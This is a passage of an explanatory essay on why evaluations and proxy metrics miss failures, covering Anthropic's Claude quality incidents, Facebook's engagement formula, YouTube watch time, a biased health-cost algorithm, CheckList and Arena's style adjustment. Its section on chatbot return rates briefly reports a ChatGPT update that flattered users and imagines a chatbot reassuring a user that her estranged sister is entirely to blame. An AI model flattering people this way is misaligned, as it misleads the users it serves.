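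The first bug was hard to detect largely because it affected such a small share of requests. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose the pass rate on those requests fell from 70% to 50%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.16 points, and a comparison of two independent runs would need about 1.3 million tasks per version to detect the drop with 80% power. For more than three weeks, an ordinary overall score therefore had almost no chance of exposing the bug. With 16% affected, the drop would be 3.2 points, which a few thousand tasks could reveal.

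Anthropic also says its evals missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a faulty line of code, notices the error and corrects it, an eval that checks only the finished program records a pass. A user watching it work would see the mistake and have to wait for the correction. The score therefore drops less than the quality users experience, and detecting that smaller drop takes more tasks.

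Anthropic's tests may have missed the routing error partly because of a gap in coverage, not only because of noise. One of the company's remedies was to run quality evals continuously on the systems that serve real users, to catch such problems. This suggests that its earlier tests did not regularly pass through the faulty part of the system. If so, running more of them would not have helped.

Privacy rules made the investigation harder. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that these limits protect privacy but keep engineers from examining the interactions they need "to identify or reproduce bugs". The limits matter most for small failures, because a few clear examples can reveal a bug that barely changes a score. Automatic classifiers, like those OpenAI used to study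 emotional attachment, could search for some symptoms without anyone reading the conversations, but only for symptoms that someone had thought to describe.

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and began investigating only when complaints became more frequent and persistent later that month. By then, developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. When complaints surged on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a traffic routing change made that day. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks the community for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

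Besides running evals on live systems, Anthropic developed evals that better distinguish a working set-up from a broken one. It promised tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy, and replaced the approximate method of choosing words with an exact one, at a small loss of efficiency. It also began checking for unexpected characters before each release. This last check has high statistical power, so it can reveal a bug that might hardly change the overall pass rate. If stray Thai characters normally appear in one English answer in 100,000 and a bug raises this to one in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 answers would typically contain about ten cases, while a healthy system would usually produce none.

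InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and the plan to rely even more on evals. A unit test checks whether one piece of code gives a known correct result, for example whether a function returns the most probable word, so it can expose a fault without thousands of tasks. Hearn's criticism seems fair for faults that appear every time, but the third bug occurred only under certain conditions, and a unit test run under other conditions would have passed.

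### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Users began complaining about Claude Code in March 2026, and Anthropic again took weeks to find all the causes. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published that April, traces the decline in quality to three changes in the product built around the models.

| Change | In effect | Users exposed | What tests showed before release |
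|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Those who kept the default | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those who resumed a session after more than an hour | No fault |
| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 to 20 | Those using the new instructions | No fault |

Anthropic writes that the changes together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because they affected different users at different times. A user who complained in early March could have experienced only the first change, while one who complained on April 18 was probably describing the third.

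The first change was to effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Some users had found that Claude thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. It had detected a small loss of intelligence in its evals and judged the shorter waits to be worth it, so noise doesn't explain the decision. Anthropic reversed the change after users said they would rather have the higher setting by default.

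The second change was meant to save work when someone returned to a session after a long break. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can check why it made each edit. Anthropic intended to clear the old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasoning, and seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug also appears to have used up customers' allowances faster.

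This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Once engineers started looking, they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case", are routine for some customers. Willison (2026), who often leaves sessions for an hour or even a day before returning, had 11 of them open when he wrote about the postmortem. An overall score would have mixed these sessions with many unaffected ones, so comparing resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones could have exposed the bug with far fewer tasks.

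The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, a model that tended to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the chosen evals. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits.

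The postmortem gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error for this result. The result also came from one of several evals, so the problem of multiple comparisons applies too. A similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though both may have been tested on the same tasks. Anthropic didn't need to be certain, because withdrawing the instruction was easy and the main drawback was longer replies. A team can reasonably require less evidence to reverse a line of text than to shut down a service.

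Anthropic says it could identify and fix the faults because users sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. Its engineers then traced the reasoning bug and measured the effect of the length limits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit that Stella Laurenzo published, covering 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions by the model. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before changing code to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found.

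Some users doubted the company's explanation, and one commenter suspected that Anthropic had cleared the old reasoning to save money and was using shorter waits as an excuse. The postmortem says the change was meant to reduce the cost of resuming a session for users, so cost was at least part of the motive. But the bug made later requests more expensive to process, which does little to support the suspicion that Anthropic was deliberately saving money.

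### When complaints resemble ordinary variation

In both postmortems, Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. This is a strong defence for the early weeks of the 2025 incident. Suppose a company receives 1,000 complaints about quality in a normal week, give or take 100, and that people are ten times as likely to complain about a misrouted answer as about any other. A bug affecting 0.8% of requests would add about 72 complaints, which is within the usual variation. If it affected 16% of requests for a whole week, it would add about 1,440, far more than the usual variation.

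Users can also mistake bad luck for a decline in quality. If an unchanged assistant fails 30% of tasks, about 810 of every 100,000 people who give it four tasks will see it fail all four. Some of them will conclude that the company has made it worse. Their reports will be sincere and may include convincing examples.

If a team investigated every alarm and took one week to rule out each of the 18 false ones that a daily eval produces in a year, it would spend more than a third of the year on faults that did not exist. A team that has chased several false alarms may also take the next real one less seriously.

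The defence that a failure looked like noise is weaker when complaints contain details that chance doesn't explain. Random variation can make Claude solve fewer tasks, but it is unlikely to produce a cluster of English answers containing Thai words. Sorting complaints by date, model and type of session can also reveal patterns that don't show in the total. Anthropic admits that in 2025 it had no clear way to link the reports to recent changes. It could have reduced this problem by keeping a searchable list of changes alongside incoming complaints.

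Releasing changes gradually would help distinguish a fault from a general shift in users' mood. If a random half of users gets a new default, news stories and online rumours should affect both halves about equally, so a difference in their complaint rates probably comes from the change. Anthropic already released infrastructure changes to small "canary" groups before the 2025 incident. Small groups limit the damage from a bad release but produce less data, so a problem affecting 0.8% of requests may go unnoticed.

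Complaints are also a less reliable warning when nobody is watching the model work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that people using Claude Code interactively can see and correct a drop in quality, but that in automated work the drop goes unnoticed until several tasks later. As more work runs unattended, a company may hear about a fault later even if it affects just as many tasks.

### The same weakness in a different layer

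The 2026 incident happened after Anthropic had promised more sensitive evals, continuous tests on live systems and better tools for investigating complaints. Its evals and its employees' own use again failed to reproduce the problems at first. But the 2025 faults affected the servers that run the models, whereas the 2026 faults affected Claude Code's default setting, its handling of old sessions and its written instructions. Evals that sent single requests directly to a working model would have missed the reasoning bug, however many tasks they included.

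The second incident therefore doesn't show that the earlier remedies failed at what they were designed to do. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm in 2026 that its servers were unaffected. That may reflect better monitoring, though the company doesn't credit the changes made after 2025. Anthropic doesn't report in either postmortem how many other faults its evals caught before release, so outsiders can't calculate what share of faults the evals missed.

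Anthropic seems to have applied the lesson of 2025 too narrowly. It had learned that its evals were not sensitive enough to the problems users were experiencing. Yet seven months later, it approved new instructions because a limited set of evals showed no decline. It now promises to run a broad set of evals on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to test the effect of each line. Changes that might make the model less intelligent will go through a waiting period and a gradual release. More employees will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public, which should make them more likely to run into the faults customers report.

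## Failures that a stand-in measure records as success

A stand-in measure, or proxy, is a metric that a team uses in place of something harder to measure. A failure can raise a proxy's score, and running more tests then only makes the team surer of the wrong conclusion. More tests do help when a failure slightly lowers the score.

Suppose a team can't tell whether its chatbot solves people's problems, so it counts how many users come back within a week. Version A solves 80% of problems and version B only 50%. Of the users whose problem the chatbot solved, 40% return with something new. Of the rest, 60% return because they still need an answer. The return rates are:

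- Version A: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%
- Version B: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%

Version B, the worse one, wins the A/B test on return rate. With 100,000 users on each version, the margin of error on the difference is less than half a percentage point, so the result looks beyond doubt. If most disappointed users had given up and only 20% had returned, version A would have won by 36% to 30%. The return rate ranks the versions correctly only if people come back more often after a success than after a failure, and the team can't tell whether they do from the return rate alone.

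An employee who worries about a behaviour that no metric counts at least has no number to argue against. If a stand-in measure records that behaviour as success, colleagues can answer the worry by pointing to a rising line on the dashboard, and the more closely they watch it, the more reassured they will be.

Managers may also know that a rising metric reflects some harm and choose growth anyway. Facebook, YouTube and a widely used American health algorithm are good tests of that explanation because outsiders have obtained internal documents, testimony or data on each.

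### Facebook's points for interaction

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before, according to Metz's account of internal documents for CNN Business. That December the company quickly settled on a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). In early 2018 it began using MSI to rank posts in the News Feed, the personalised scroll where people spent most of their time on Facebook.

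Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He cited research that found passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal* that Facebook privately feared people might eventually stop using it if they kept interacting less. According to a data scientist's 2020 memo, the teams that studied the decline "never really figured out" its cause.

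Facebook's internal points system gave 1 point for a like. It gave 5 for a reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation, and 30 for a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook had treated each reaction emoji, including the angry face, as worth five likes since 2017. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that the company took an emoji as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression.

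Before multipliers, a baby photo with 200 likes and 10 significant comments would score 500 points. A political insult with 20 likes, 40 angry faces and 60 significant comments would score 2,020. The published weights don't distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones, so a quarrel between strangers could score highly as meaningful interaction.

Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in the autumn of 2018. A BuzzFeed list mocking things that white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth the same as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", while posts about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. BuzzFeed had a commercial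 interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own data scientists took the complaint seriously.

By the company's usual measures, the change had worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, so part of the theory behind MSI was sound. But data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, within months of the launch, and many said that the quality of their feeds had declined.

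### What Facebook's researchers proposed

Internal researchers later wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new formula weighted heavily. In an April 2019 report, two researchers passed on a Polish party's estimate that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

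These are the parties' own explanations, and a party that wants to attack its rivals may prefer to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The clashes could explain much of that rise.

Facebook's tests of a remedy are better evidence of cause and effect. The formula included a component called "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health information limited the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

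In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in a memo afterwards that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

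Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. This is true but doesn't answer the narrower charge that the formula rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer. He said people will exploit any system like this in some ways, which is why Facebook had a team to find and reduce the damage. He also said the company had come to believe that, for political content, the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

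The documents fit different explanations at different dates. At the launch, Facebook's managers probably didn't foresee the effect on politics. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said the platform had grown too complex for anyone there to understand how the change might backfire. By 2019 researchers had described the harm in writing. In April 2020 the responsible team told the chief executive about it, and he chose to make protecting the metric a condition of any remedy.

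His reasons for the choice are less clear. If Zuckerberg still believed that MSI measured something good for users, he may have seen a trade-off between two benefits to users, while his researchers saw a trade-off between users' interests and growth. A stand-in measure makes it hard for outsiders, and perhaps even the manager, to tell these positions apart. The documents are also incomplete. Gizmodo, which published a guide to them, calls them "unfiltered, if fragmented".

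As a remedy, Facebook eventually reduced the value of an angry-face reaction to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's brief summary of the article by Merril and Oremus.

### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube has replaced its stand-in measure more than once, and each replacement corrected one error but left another. Its early homepage promoted the videos with the most views. In a 2021 article, Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, describes a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights but clicks on one video after another and finds only people in their bedrooms discussing the match. When success is measured by views, each of those disappointing clicks counts as a success. YouTube therefore added watch time to its recommendation system in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%.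 The company accepted this large drop in a prominent metric because it believed watch time was closer to what viewers valued.

In 2013 YouTube set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, according to *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026). Susan Wojcicki embraced the target when she became chief executive in 2014, and Bloomberg reports that YouTube reached it in October 2016.

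A video that someone abandons after a few seconds adds little to watch time, but an evening that the viewer later regrets counts in full, and so does an hour spent on a convincing video claiming that the moon landing was faked. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

Some employees saw the problem while the total was rising. In April 2019 Bloomberg published an investigation based on conversations with more than twenty current and former staff. Some of them called the problem "bad virality", according to Bastone's *YouTube reportedly ignored employee warnings of 'bad virality'*. Engadget's *YouTube execs reportedly shrugged off warnings about toxic videos* (2019) reports that others tracked how common and popular toxic videos were to show senior managers the extent of the problem. YouTube rejected a privacy engineer's suggestion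 to stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules, then adopted it years later, in January 2019.

According to Bloomberg's summary, an employee grouped videos into a new category, the "alt-right", in early 2018 and found from internal engagement data that it was among the most popular on the site, along with music, sport and gaming. The hours spent watching these videos had already been counted in the total as progress towards the goal. Bloomberg also reported that lawyers advised employees who didn't work on moderation to avoid searching for questionable videos on their own. Whatever the legal reasons, this advice would have reduced the chance that someone outside the moderation teams found problems that didn't show up in the total.

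YouTube denied that Wojcicki was inattentive to these problems or that it put engagement above everything else. In a statement to Engadget, it listed two years of changes, including raising the number of people working on content issues across Google, its parent company, to 10,000. Most of the measures that Bastone and Engadget describe date from late 2017 or later, after YouTube had reached its target.

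### Asking viewers what they thought

YouTube had meanwhile begun to measure viewers' opinions. Jim McFadden, a software engineer, particularly liked a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace, but realised that "there’s nothing really in our data about how much I like this". He also worried that people felt they were wasting the hours they spent each night on comedy clips and sports highlights. From January 2017 the company used an ongoing survey of nearly 10% of users to adjust its recommendations, according to Arab News. One version asked whether a video from the past week was among the best or the worst the person had seen.

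By 2021 YouTube was calculating "valued watchtime", which counts only videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. Most people don't answer surveys, so a model predicts how they would have answered. The company keeps some real answers out of the model's training to check its predictions. Beaupré of YouTube, quoted in Search Engine Journal, says the aim is to understand how viewers feel about the time they spend, as well as what they do.

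A survey can show that viewers regret watching a video, but not that a video they enjoyed was false. Goodrow acknowledged in 2017 that people "report satisfaction on quite a variety of things", and that a viewer who loved a video about a moon landing hoax would cause YouTube to recommend it more widely. For such subjects, the company turned to trained evaluators, who judge whether a video is inaccurate or potentially harmful, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer of these borderline videos, which it said made up less than 1% of its content. Americans' viewing of recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to then fell by 70%.

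YouTube argues that it never stood to gain much from these videos. Many advertisers avoid them, and videos claiming that the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than those that say it is round. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style content, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. If similar remedies would not have reduced watch time either, managers who rejected them to protect it misjudged their own interests. These are the company's figures, though, and an average for all viewers is weak evidence about the minority who watched many such videos. The Mozilla Foundation maintains that YouTube has continued to put engagement ahead of well-being, despite what it says about satisfaction.

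The billion-hour goal came up again in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction. Goodrow testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time", according to Dawn, while the plaintiff's lawyer pointed out that his pay rose with the company's share price. Goodrow also said that YouTube would regard relentless scrolling as a failure, according to Channels Television's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). He may be sincere, but a target for total hours doesn't distinguish compulsive viewing from viewing that people value.

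The jury found Google and Meta liable for harming a teenager's mental health and returned a $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In a separate trial that August, Arturo Béjar, who had worked on Meta's survey of young users, testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety, NPR reported. Both trials were about harm to young people, so they add only indirect evidence about why Facebook kept its 2018 formula or why YouTube rejected the engineer's proposal.

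Ignorance is a poor explanation for YouTube's delay after 2016, because an employee raised the problem in a meeting that Wojcicki convened after that year's presidential election. Bloomberg describes the executives as "either unable or unwilling" to act, which leaves open whether they chose growth or disagreed about the remedy. In the autumn of 2017, Wojcicki proposed a radical overhaul of the service to Google's chief executive, who rejected it. The rejection looks like a choice, but some of the delay may reflect real difficulty in finding a better measure. Bloomberg notes that the overhaul could have inadvertently rewarded creators who thrived on outrage.

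### Predicting cost in place of illness

Facebook and YouTube had an obvious reason to welcome their numbers because they sell advertising. The same kind of error arose in American hospitals with a measure meant to find patients who needed help.

Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to identify the patients likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools.

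The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, and hospitals used that prediction to measure how ill the patient would be. At the large academic hospital in the study, the programme automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, including their scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results.

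A score R treats two groups alike with respect to an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

When the software's scores were checked against medical costs, Black and White patients with similar scores had similar results. At the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A team that checked accuracy separately by race, the usual remedy for a misleading average, would have found little wrong.

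Judged by patients' health, the software failed. Among patients at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty, distance, mistrust and doctors' behaviour can all keep a sick person from getting treatment. Untreated patients cost less, so the software, which used cost to stand in for health, recorded a failure of care as a sign of good health.

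The researchers simulated replacing the healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of automatic selections from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which no software would have in advance, so 46.5% is a measure of the gap, not a forecast of what a better product would achieve. The researchers also trained three new predictors on the same kind of records, changing only the outcome each one predicted.

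| Outcome the software predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three were reasonably good at finding expensive patients and sick ones, so a buyer comparing overall accuracy might have thought they were almost interchangeable. But the choice of outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

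Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The evidence that the company didn't know about the failure is much stronger here than for Facebook or YouTube. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A company that had knowingly accepted the bias would have had little reason to cooperate so readily, except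 perhaps to protect its reputation.

This ignorance was avoidable, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones. But predicting cost was normal in the industry and partly reasonable, since the programmes were also meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used products on how accurately they predicted cost, so a company that consulted this comparison would have found its product judged by the same stand-in measure.

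The hospital's records already contained the diagnoses needed for a better test, and the test may not need data from many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that checks possible outcome measures for this kind of distortion, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of the three. Someone still has to suspect the stand-in measure and propose alternatives to compare.

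### Return visits to a chatbot

Chatbot companies face a similar choice of measure. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came to do. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

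For many uses, the return rate is a sensible measure of whether users were helped. A programmer who gets bad code can try other tools, so bad answers probably lower the rate. It is less reliable when people can't easily judge the answer, or when they come back for comfort. Someone who returns every night to hear that an estranged sister is entirely to blame counts as a regular user, just as a satisfied programmer does. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe for a long time, but that doesn't show that people who keep subscribing have been helped.

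OpenAI had already seen favourable usage data for the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, which it withdrew that spring. In the same August statement, it said it was working on better ways to judge whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, so that it would not rely only on their immediate reaction to an answer.

To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot, record their ratings and return visits, and ask some weeks later how the problems they brought had turned out. The four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT was long enough, but it measured loneliness and dependence, not whether the advice had worked. YouTube asks viewers about videos from the past week, and a chatbot company could run a similar survey, asking users a week later whether an answer had helped. This would be cheaper than a trial but less direct. Users could report a recipe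 that failed or a letter that got no reply, but someone who still believed a wrong explanation of a blood test would not know to report it, so the company would need a doctor to check the answer.

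## What a tool shows first

A team can miss a failure despite having a number that would expose it, because the number is on a second screen, in a column nobody sorts by, or in a test that is off by default. Changing a tool's default view usually takes seconds, so the default may not matter much to professional AI developers.

### Why people keep the default

People stay with a tool's default view partly because checking the others takes effort. At three minutes each, 20 alternative views would take an hour a day, and on most days nothing would be wrong. An expert can open any of them but needs a reason to pick one, and the default view may not provide it.

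People also take a default as a recommendation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched data scientists use software that explains a model's predictions. Several trusted it because it was popular or publicly available. One participant did not fully understand the quantities on the charts, called SHAP values, but assumed the tool was "showing SHAP values for a reason".

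Everyone who opens the tool also sees the same default figure, so anyone who prefers a different one has to explain why. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about public leaderboards, and all eight distrusted the rankings. But the three who studied language processing said that reviewers of their papers expected comparisons with the best-performing models, so they could not ignore the rankings.

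The study concludes that all eight researchers kept using rankings as rough guides, but its details are more mixed. Five had barely heard of leaderboards before, only three described using them to narrow a search, and seven relied mainly on colleagues' advice. The influence of a shared reference point is therefore clearest in the one field that judges papers by it.

One interviewee, a researcher, wanted "separate scores for math, coding, multilingual" instead of a single number. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* shows that Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, already calculates separate ratings for math and coding, so the researcher may have been asking for something already available within a click or two.

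Chartbeat found that editors preferred its dial to the metrics in the most prominent corner of the screen, so appearing first doesn't guarantee attention. Experiments better measure how much the first view matters.

### A list of things to test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, created CheckList, a method and a software tool for testing language models. Its user starts from a grid instead of an accuracy score. The rows are ten abilities, such as coping with typos, negation, people's names and the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

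- simple examples with a known answer
- changes that should make no difference, such as replacing one city with another
- changes that should have a predictable effect, such as adding an insult to a complaint, which should not make it more positive

An empty cell in the grid reminds the user of something nobody has tested.

The researchers first tried CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial service that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The team already used public benchmarks and its own tests of negation and emojis, and it added new examples whenever it fixed a bug. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20, with the researchers' help. The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them in the next version.

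Some of the new tests covered abilities the team had never considered, and others covered negation more thoroughly than the team's existing benchmark did. In the researchers' own earlier tests, Microsoft's model had failed on every sentence of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't," which suggests how much such a benchmark can miss.

This session had no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated testing with expert help might have uncovered new bugs even without a grid. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with 18 people from industry and universities who had at least intermediate experience with language software. Each spent two hours, including instructions, testing a model that judged whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. The model was more accurate than people on the standard benchmark.

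Six participants received no further guidance, six received short descriptions of the abilities to test, and six received those descriptions plus tools for generating many examples from a template. The table shows the average for each participant.

| | No list | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
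| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounts for most of the improvement. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations, the gap between 2.2 and 5.5 bugs is almost four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance even with six people in each group. The further gain of 0.7 bugs from templates is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

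People without the list mostly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms, with a few tests of who did what to whom. None of them tested the order of events, although in the researchers' tests the model wrongly treated questions that differed only in "before" and "after" as duplicates 98% of the time. In the fault-tree experiments, people hardly noticed when a branch was missing from a diagram. In this study, people who had the list looked for faults in the categories the others had missed, and found them.

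Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, which could have made the tool look better than it was. But someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again, with almost identical overall results. A more serious limit is that the experiment compared a good list with no list. The researchers had already used the same abilities to find faults in this model, so they knew the list pointed to productive areas to test, an advantage that a team choosing its own first screen doesn't have.

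### Seeing a fault and explaining it away

People can miss a fault even when a tool displays it. Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant had one of two explanation tools: one drew a separate curve for each input, such as age or education, and the other used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

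The researchers had put realistic problems into the data. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, which produced a spike on the chart. Four of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the others remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. Only one participant noticed that three job categories were the same employer under different names.

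Five of the six problems in the study were in the data, and participants found them in 21 of 55 possible instances. Ten of those 21 came when the researchers asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today. The researchers counted even a sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

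The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, randomly assigning them to one of the two tools and to either correct or scrambled charts. The scrambled charts had rearranged labels, so the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated it on the ready side of the scale.

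People read the separate curves more accurately than the SHAP charts and with less mental effort. The tools explained different models, but the models were almost equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%), so the design of the display probably explains much of the gap. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model based on nonsensical charts.

Everyone in both studies had charts, so the results can't show whether people would have found more faults without them. The survey took about 44 minutes, and no participant faced consequences from deploying the model. The tools also explained individual models and were not dashboards for comparing versions. Even so, the spike at 38 suggests that adding a chart may not be enough to solve the problem.

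The same caution applies to software that suggests where a model is weak, such as EvalTree. The weak areas it found usually held up on new questions, but the EvalTree paper did not test whether a team that sees them finds more faults, or finds them sooner, than a team that doesn't. People could accept a suggested weak area as readily as they accepted the spike.

### One set of votes, two rankings

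On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They tend to prefer long answers with many headings and lists, so a model can rise in the ranking partly through its style. In August 2024, the research group LMSYS introduced an optional adjustment for style, which it described in *Does style matter?* (2024).

The adjustment estimates how much style affects the votes, along with how strong each model is, so that a model gets less credit for wins its style would predict. It covers the length of the answer and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, it starts from this quantity:

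(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

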